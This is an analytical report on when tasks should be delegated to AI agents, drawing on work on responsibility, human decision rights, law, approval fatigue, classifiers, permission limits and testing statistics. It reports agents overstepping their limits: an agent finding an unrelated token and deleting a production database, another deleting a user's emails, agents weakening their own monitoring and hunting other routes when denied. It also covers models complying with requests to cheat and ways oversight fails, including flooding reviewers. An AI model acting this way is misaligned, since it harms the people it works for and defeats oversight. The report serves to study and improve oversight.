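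To tell which rule applies, a manager can ask whether the value of the work depends on who does it. If a customer returns a present because the person it was for has died, the shop owes her the right amount of money, and an agent can calculate that as well as anyone. But if the shop also sends a letter of sympathy, she may feel cheated on learning that an agent wrote it, however well it reads. Her reaction doesn't prove that the shop wronged her, since people also objected to cash machines, but it does show that part of the letter's value lies in a person having written it, which a better agent can't supply.

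### Who answers for the mistake

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody deserves the blame for what a learning machine does. People hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can normally predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so they may lack that control. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of what they do.

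Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers could not foresee that choice, and may have warned the army that the system was unpredictable. The commander did not order it. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

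Critics reply that whoever releases something unpredictable has chosen to take the risk. The law already makes a tiger's owner pay for the harm it does, however careful the owner was, and a company can accept the same liability for its agents. This works well when money can make up for the harm. If the refund agent cheats a customer, the shop pays her back, and she has little reason to care whether anyone deserved blame.

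It works less well for Sparrow's case. A commander who took every reasonable precaution doesn't deserve prison for an act nobody could foresee, and compensation is a poor answer to a killing that would have been a war crime if a soldier had done it. People do accept that nobody is to blame for some deaths, such as when a part fails in a well-maintained car. The responsibility gap is therefore a strong reason to exclude agents mainly from acts that are acceptable only if somebody decides on them and answers for them, such as killing or punishing a person. For other tasks, it is a reason to settle liability first. An organisation can name the employee who would answer for a serious error and check whether that employee could have foreseen or prevented it, since otherwise they would be blamed without being responsible.

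### Reasons, and a person to hear them

A third argument starts from the person the decision affects. Catherine Taylor, in Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check. The check was wrong, and the error was found only because one official took the trouble to look. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) retells this story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil as the most powerful case for a right to a human decision, though he goes on to reject that right.

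People in Taylor's position want to know why they lost and to give their side to somebody who can change the result. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, so automation changes the nature of the decision as well as who makes it. They think judging people involves emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be.

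*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) makes this argument more precise. A lender could draw many reasonable rules from the same data, and each would fail a different set of people. The lender can't tell in advance who those people are, because if it could, it would correct the rule for them. Any applicant may therefore be an exception, and a low average error rate doesn't show that the rule is right about her. The argument is stronger when many lenders use the same model, because she can't avoid its mistake by trying another bank.

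### The case for the more accurate decision-maker

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers these arguments as they apply to American government decisions, such as those about benefits and bail. He finds that none supports a general right to a human decision.

He points out that even in criminal cases, American law promises a process with an acceptable error rate, not a correct result for each person. The evidence he cites suggests that machine-learning tools often make fewer errors than people on tasks both can do. If so, requiring a human decision means wronging more people. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a model that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes. People took over the choices and found far fewer.

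People are also inconsistent. American federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, a simple set of rules for turning the facts of a crime into a range of punishments, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply. One study that Huq cites found that they had doubled, so that a defendant assigned a harsh judge could get an extra six months. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. A defendant can therefore be treated arbitrarily even after a hearing and a human decision.

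Huq doubts that letting people appeal automated decisions to a human helps. Several studies found that accuracy fell when probation officers overrode a risk score. The people who appeal also don't always have good cases. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who contest low grades that their children deserved, and win.

Appeals can add errors. In an invented example, an agent refuses 1,000 benefit claims, 50 of them wrongly. Of those 50 claimants, 30 appeal, as do 370 whom the agent refused correctly. The reviewer reverses 80 per cent of the wrong refusals and 10 per cent of the correct ones. That corrects 24 wrongful refusals but pays 37 people who don't qualify, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 63. An agency that considers a wrongful refusal more than about one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment (37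 ÷ 24) should still allow the appeals. Huq would answer that wrongful payments have victims too, because the money could have gone to someone in need. Whether to allow appeals therefore depends on how accurate the reviewer is, which the agency can measure, and on how the agency weighs the two errors.

Huq's alternative is a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a tool that rests on sound data, meets professional standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. He rules out machine decisions where there is too little past data, where nothing measurable can stand in for what is being decided, and where the decision has an ethical component, which he thinks is true of much of what courts do. But he bases these limits on what the technology can do, so they are conditional exclusions in the terms used here.

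He was also writing about tools that turn data into a score. A present-day agent can read a claimant's letter, ask her a question and write out its reasons, so it differs less from a hearing than those tools did. The written reasons may not be what produced the decision, though that is true of people as well. The strongest remaining argument for having a person decide is that the public can question, overrule and dismiss an official. This argument concerns who should hold power over others, so comparing error rates can't settle it. It applies far more to a judge or a benefits office than to a shop, whose customers can go elsewhere.

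### Whether delegating changes the person who delegates

Delegating a task to an agent may also affect the person who gives the instructions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this, most of which used a standard game. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported each result. They were paid one cent for a reported one, rising to six cents for a reported six, so they could earn more by lying.

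In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. The share who stayed honest depended heavily on the method:

| How the participant reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By giving the program a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train it | About 50% |
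| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions let people profit from a lie without having to spell it out. The drop to 75 per cent surprised the researchers, because it is hard to write a rule that turns a two into a six and still pretend to be honest.

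The 15 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. A participant who left the dial near the middle out of indifference therefore counted as a partial cheat. The main findings still held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead. The stakes were at most 60 cents, and people may behave differently when they could lose their job for lying.

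The later studies used written instructions and real language models. In the die game, people were no more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask another person. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied in about 25 to 40 per cent of cases, even though refusing cost them money. The four models complied in about 95 per cent of cases in the die game and 60 per cent in a second game about declaring income for tax. Warnings reduced the models' compliance, and the most effective was an explicit ban on the specific lie, placed at the end of the user's own instructions. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

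In other experiments, delegation made people more cooperative. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this result for a game in which group members must together contribute enough to avert a shared loss. The effect of delegation evidently depends on the situation and on how people give their instructions.

If a shop owner tells a clerk to "get refund costs down", and the only way is to mislead customers, the clerk may refuse or complain. An agent may mislead them without the owner ever explicitly asking it to, and the shop then loses an informal safeguard. A firm can replace part of that safeguard without banning any task, by writing down what the agent may not do to reach its target and having someone other than the owner read a sample of what it tells customers.

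### What the law reserves to people

Few laws bar machines from a task entirely. More often, the law lets a machine prepare a decision but requires a person to make it, supervise it or hear complaints about it.

| Rule | What it covers | Ban, or a person required? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A person must take a real part, with exceptions |
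| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Listed uses, such as social scoring | Ban on the use |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | A person must be able to oversee and stop the system |
| US "inherently governmental functions" | For example, directing prosecutions | A federal employee must decide; contractors may prepare |
| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A person required, but not legally binding |
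| Talks on autonomous weapons | Selecting and attacking targets | No treaty in force |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision seriously affects them. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

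That wording seemed to let a firm avoid the rule by having an employee pass on the computer's answer. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. In America, the Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar line in 2016, ruling that a risk score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community.

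The EU AI Act has banned a short list of practices since 2 February 2025. They include social scoring that leads to unfair treatment, manipulation that causes serious harm and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, inferring the emotions of workers and pupils. A firm can't make these lawful by adding an approval step. The act also forbids using AI to predict, solely from a personality profile, that someone will commit a crime, but it lets software support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime.

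For high-risk uses, the EU's AI Act requires developers to build systems that people can understand, override and stop, and requires the organisations that use them to assign competent staff to oversee them. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The act's preamble says that people must make the final decisions in court. The oversight duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A separate EU law already requires large online platforms to involve qualified staff when users complain about moderation.

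Requiring a person's involvement does not ensure that it helps. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people often can't provide the supervision these policies require, so the policies can make bad algorithms seem respectable.

American contracting law has reserved tasks for much longer, though it was written to restrict private companies. A 1998 statute defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. Official lists include commanding troops, conducting foreign relations and awarding contracts. Contractors may still collect facts and give advice, so most of the reserved tasks are steps within a larger job. One official test is whether the work involves discretion that commits the government to one course of action among several. The rules don't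 settle whether the same limits apply when an agency runs an autonomous agent itself. But they are meant to keep public power with people who answer to the public, which is at least as strong a reason to keep these tasks from an agent as from a company.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement between the two countries. It has no means of verification and covers only the decision itself. Software could still supply the warning that an attack is under way, and a president with a few minutes to respond would have little chance to check it.

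Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution that favoured more talks, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Many states want to ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and to regulate the rest. The Geneva group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026, but it works by consensus, so any military power can block a treaty. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack.

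### The dispute of November 2026

Until recently, most people who discussed handing decisions to machines assumed the machines would be worse than people at making them, or only slightly better. In November 2026, the heads of leading AI companies argued in public about what to do if machines become far better. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems.

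Supporters extend the argument about accuracy. They reason that if AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to let it would lead to deaths and may be irrational or even unethical. They compare it with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once these are clearly safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" society would want to turn decisions over to AI. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people decide worse.

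Opponents fear that a series of steps that each look reasonable will lead to a society that people no longer run. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. His colleague Dean Ball had criticised a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will increasingly control governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

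Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reported his claim that the Axios article had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task. He compared government by AI to autocracy, which would be wrong even if it were efficient. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. According to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026), he had a "mixed" view of letting AI do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug from start to finish. He thought that using AI too autonomously to build the next AI systems might need limits. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human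 control while building much the same products, and Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans.

Altman and Amodei each called handing society over to AI a "terrible idea", so the two camps are closer on government than their quarrel suggests. They still disagree about how many tasks people can hand over, one at a time, before doing the work becomes hard to distinguish from governing. For example, a system given the task of setting every hospital's priorities also decides who gets treated.

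On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He proposed four principles as the basis for an international "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The first, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene. The others are openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and AI as a force for good.

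Burnham's rule is permanent, but it doesn't reserve any particular task for people. An agent could run a power station or a benefits office as long as people could see what it was doing and stop it. The rule and the case for handing over authority conflict only where stopping the system would usually make things worse. There, a supporter of handover would remove the override to save lives, while Burnham would keep it because the people who gave it up might never get it back.

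## Approval steps and permission limits: whether safeguards make a risky task acceptable

Most of the published frameworks permit risky tasks with human approval instead of ruling them out. An approval step, where the agent must wait for a person to allow its next action, is easy to add and keeps a human formally in charge. But the frameworks are relying on that person to notice when something is wrong. Whether approval makes a risky task acceptable depends on how many bad actions the person stops.

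### One dangerous command among many

Claude Code used to ask users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how carefully people read such requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

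The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. When Anthropic ran the same commands through the classifier in its "auto mode", an AI model that checks actions in the user's place, the classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

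The decline fits what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people who keep seeing harmless requests stop reading them. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main problem.

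Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, ran the study and published it to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own systems and had nothing to lose, so developers guarding their own databases might do better. The classifier may also do worse on real mistakes than on clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions where Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent.

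Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Errors that both checks miss

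An organisation could require both a person and a classifier to allow each action. Anthropic reports that a classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and the testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

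The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands and the testers caught 6 of those, so 110 passed both checks. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught 13.6 per cent of the 116, or about 16. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and software.

Two checks therefore protect less than they would if their misses were independent. Multiplying the miss rates (86.4 per cent × 11 per cent) gives 9.5 per cent of the commands getting through, but 10.4 per cent did. The difference is small only because the testers caught so little. Suppose a better reviewer caught 60 per cent of all dangerous commands but, like the testers, had a catch rate only 38 per cent as high on the ones the classifier missed. About 8.5 per cent would then get through, rather than the 4.4 per cent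 expected from multiplying the miss rates. A second check adds more if it uses different information. At the online shop, a weekly limit on total refunds would catch some errors that neither a clerk nor a classifier could detect from a single payment.

The calculation also assumes that the person can't overrule the classifier, but many products send flagged actions to the user, who can allow them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this arrangement, among others, by asking 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. For one group, a model reviewed every action first and referred all seven to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them.

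Some of those approvals were reasonable. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested call that did little harm. But they still approved 40 per cent of the other actions. An approval step after a good automatic check can therefore let through much of what the check blocked, and a shop that wants a firm block shouldn't let the clerk on duty lift it alone.

### Why people approve what they should refuse

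People ignored permission requests long before there were agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises earlier research, which found that few users read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people accepted consent notices that looked like familiar boilerplate. With agents, the request may also lack the information a person needs to judge it.

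*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, approval was automatic. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

People who review an agent's output carefully are not necessarily careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often, so awareness of the risk is evidently not enough to prevent it. The developers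 volunteered and described their own habits, so the exact percentage may not hold elsewhere.

A related problem is automation complacency, in which people watch a system less closely because it is usually right. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that banks have begun to worry about it. Complacency makes better agents harder to supervise, because a reviewer who finds an error every thousand cases has much less reason to keep looking than one who finds an error every ten.

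Green uses similar evidence to criticize human oversight. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and found that they relied on people to do things that most studies suggest people can't do reliably. People still tended to defer to a machine even after training and explicit instructions to check its work. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

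Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight reassures the public that a faulty system is safe and shifts blame from the managers who chose the system to the junior staff who operate it. A clerk who has to approve 500 refunds a day will miss some bad ones and will be recorded as the approver of each one. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. If staff often have to correct an algorithm, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

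### When a person's approval is worth having

Defenders of oversight can reply that most of this evidence concerns people who had too many requests, too little information or no real power to refuse, and that people do better under better conditions. Green himself cites a study of a child-welfare system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the system's errors. In Yan's study, the participants who decided on every action themselves blocked about 60 per cent of those that went beyond the task, compared with 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's experiment. They had only 18 plain-language requests to read, more than a third of which deserved refusal. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions mattered most, and Yan's participants had no real money or data at risk.

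*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. It compares a system that sends a person about five actions a day to review with one that sends about 500, and argues that a malicious action is much more likely to get past the reviewer in the second. Attackers could exploit this by first flooding a reviewer with harmless requests.

Making approval requests rare helps only if the reviewer also has time to check them and authority to refuse. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing their agents' actions because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. A clerk must also be able to refuse without having to explain the delay to a sales manager. IMDA adds that reviewers need expertise in the work, which they may lose if they no longer do it. It also recommends that the system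 refuse an action when the supervisor can't be reached.

The value of an approval step also depends on what the person reviews. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of prompts for individual actions but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before starting work. These figures don't measure how well people spot danger. Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and many users probably reject a plan just because they want something done differently. But the 39 per cent does show that people read plans and feel free to refuse them. Users can judge a plan because they know what they wanted, whereas judging a single command often takes a specialist.

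An approval step therefore belongs where a person can see the purpose and total effect of the work. The shop's clerk could review a daily list of refunds showing the amounts, the reasons and anything unusual, then authorise the batch, instead of approving 200 refunds one by one. The payment system would refuse any payment that wasn't on the list, because approving a plan doesn't stop an agent from departing from it. The clerk could also approve individual actions that nobody can undo. These seem to make up less than 1 per cent of what agents do, so the requests should stay rare.

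The organisation still has to test whether its own approval step works. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and fast responses may be signs of rubber-stamping. But few rejections may also mean that the agent is very good. Planting errors gives a clearer answer, and Anthropic's experiment was a large test of this kind. The shop could plant wrong refunds at both the start and end of a shift, and decide beforehand what share the clerk must catch. If the clerk catches only 13.6 per cent, more than 86 per cent of the expected loss remains, and the shop should assess the task almost as if nobody were checking it.

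### Instructions and permission limits

An approval step also does nothing if the agent never reaches it. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes such a case from April 2026. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where developers try out changes. When it hit a problem with its credentials, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and a single command deleted it in nine seconds.

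The agent was operating under written safety rules. The rule it later quoted prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so read literally, the rule didn't cover deleting a database. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle" it was given. This answer, which Crane called a confession, is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates such answers after the event and they may not describe what caused the action.

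To delete the volume, the agent searched for an API token, a kind of password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave full access to the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. Crane said that Railway didn't offer narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it did, including tokens for a single project, but admitted that the process for creating a token hadn't made the choice obvious. Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but this protection didn't apply to commands sent directly by software, such as the agent's.

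The backups that PocketOS could see were on the same volume and disappeared with it. The company went back to a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site and recovered the data about two days after the deletion. The deletion was reversible, but for more than 30 hours nobody could tell Crane that. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by software.

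Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". The model weighs an instruction together with everything else it reads. The instruction may not cover the case at hand, a hidden command in a web page may contradict it, or it may drop out of the agent's working memory. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told her agent to "confirm before acting", but her inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction and began deleting her emails. She had to switch off her computer to stop it. OpenAI has also described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work.

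A permission limit works differently because another program enforces it. If the token can only change web domains, Railway's system rejects a request to delete a database, whatever the agent's reasoning. IMDA therefore prefers access controls to instructions, especially for higher-risk actions. Limits also act faster than a person watching the agent can. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

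Permission limits don't account for why an agent is doing something. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the workspace they were allowed to use but did more there than anyone wanted. Similarly, a $50 limit on refunds doesn't stop a wrong refund of $40. Agents also tend to look for another route when the system denies a request, so a limit has to cover every login and token they can reach. Classifiers can help where no fixed rule separates good actions from bad ones, but they are models themselves and can misjudge an action, so an organisation shouldn't rely on them to prevent a ruinous loss. Even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

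### How permissions widen

A limit protects only while it stays in place, and the people who find it inconvenient can often remove it. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules allowing shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) to run without an approval prompt. The figure was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. A few of these rules allowed any command. Many more allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

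Each of these rules probably made sense to the person who wrote it after repeatedly approving the same request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often, so some may have replaced approval with interruption. Interruption works when an agent goes wrong slowly, but it would not have helped at PocketOS, where the whole error took nine seconds.

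Asking people to set firm rules in advance doesn't solve the problem either. Before the simulated day began, one group of 35 people in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. For access to private data, 23 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked only actions that the task didn't need. Under their "ask" rules, participants later approved two-thirds of the requests that went beyond the task. They blocked less than the other groups but felt as much in control.

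An organisation can slow the widening of an agent's permissions by making them expire. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, requires new approval for file edits in every session, although approvals for shell commands can be permanent. The organisation can also require someone other than the agent's daily user to approve any wider rule. At the shop, a clerk who wants fewer interruptions would then have to persuade the manager who estimated the blast radius. That estimate assumed refunds of no more than $50 to the original card, so if the cap rises to $500, the manager has to redo the estimate before the agent makes another payment.

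## Putting the criteria together: a procedure with worked numbers

A manager deciding whether to hand a task to an agent can apply the criteria in a fixed order, starting with the questions that are quickest to answer and most likely to settle the decision. Finding out whether a law requires a person for the task may take an hour, while testing a written procedure on past cases can take a month.

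1. Describe the task and the access it needs. List every login, tool and action, and remove whatever the task doesn't require, because the later estimates depend on what the agent can reach.
2. Check for exclusions in law or principle. If a person must make the decision, no test result will change that, so go straight to splitting the task.
3. Estimate the lasting loss from the worst plausible error, using the formula for detection, stopping and recovery. Compare it with a limit set in advance.
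4. Ask whether somebody would catch an error in time. Credit a reviewer only with the share of planted errors that the reviewer has actually caught.
5. Test for tacit content by having an outsider decide past cases from the written procedure alone.
6. If the task fails at any point, try splitting it. Find the smallest step that causes the failure, reserve it for a person, and take the rest through the procedure again.
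7. Decide, record the reason, and name what would change the decision.

Many tasks that shouldn't be handed over whole can be split between an agent and a person, but only if the person's step still works when everything before it has gone wrong. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary of a complaint can't tell that the agent misread it. If the agent also chooses which cases reach the clerk, it decides all the others without review. According to IMDA, each of the agents behind Bank of Singapore's wealth memos only extracts, drafts or checks, and people review the work partway through and at the end.

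### Gates and scores

A task must pass the legal check, stay within the loss limit and pass the tests for verifiability and tacit content, whatever its other merits. Many organisations prefer to rate a task on several criteria and average the ratings.

Suppose a manager rates tasks from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst, on reversibility, blast radius, verifiability and tacit knowledge. Deleting the customer database gets 5 for reversibility and 5 for blast radius. It gets 1 for verifiability, because everyone would notice the deletion, and 1 for tacit knowledge, because the command is simple. The average is 3, the same as for answering customers' questions about products, which gets 3 on every criterion. A manager who permits anything up to 3 would therefore let an agent delete the database, because the two 1s offset the two 5s. Giving more weight to reversibility only changes how many good ratings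 it takes to outweigh a bad one.

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed Human–AI Integration Framework for teams that work with AI, uses gates for this reason. A team rates how well defined a task is, how easily people can verify the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done that kind of task before. If an error would be serious and the task is poorly defined or hard to verify, the task is "AI-restricted", however good the AI's record. A clear, checkable task still gets full human review if an error would be serious, even when the AI has a long record on it.

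Scores also have advantages over gates. A gate set at $10,000 admits a task with an estimated loss of $9,900 and stops one at $10,100, although either estimate could easily be wrong by half. Managers who want a task to pass will find reasons for the lower figure. Gates can also miss a task that is fairly bad in every respect. For example, a task rated 4 on every criterion passes four gates that each stop only a 5. Gates also don't help in choosing which permitted task to start with or watch most closely.

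An organisation can use gates to exclude tasks and scores to rank the rest. When an estimate falls within a factor of two of the limit, someone who gains nothing from the agent should redo the estimate.

The limits should depend on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the standard of evidence for releasing an AI model from how harmful an unsafe release would be compared with a needless delay. If the unsafe release would be 100 times as harmful, the developer should wait until the odds are at least 100 to 1 that the model is safe.

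### What clean tests can establish

Some gates need evidence that errors are rare, usually a run of tests without a failure. The 3/*n* rule of thumb for such runs follows from the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if an agent fails at a rate *p*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applying it to operations that had not yet produced a complication.

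The table applies it to a shop that handles 1,000 cases a month.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 9 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 2½ years |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 25 years |

A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Testing is therefore good at finding common errors but often misses rare ones. Kaur gives the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that handles all of them safely may still fail up to 0.57 per cent of the time, and a model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59 per cent chance of passing all 520.

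The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but test writers often produce many versions of a few basic cases. If each basic case has 25 versions and the results within each group are slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), Kaur calculates that the tests provide about 29 per cent as much information as the same number of independent tests, so 1,000 tests are worth about 290. A team can also mislead itself by restarting the count after every failure, because even if its repairs don't work, it will eventually get a clean run by luck.

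A low failure rate on the errors that testers look for is weak evidence about errors nobody has imagined. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. Their method lets testers check the estimate as often as they like and stop when it is low enough. The researchers tried it on records of real work by coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10 per cent.

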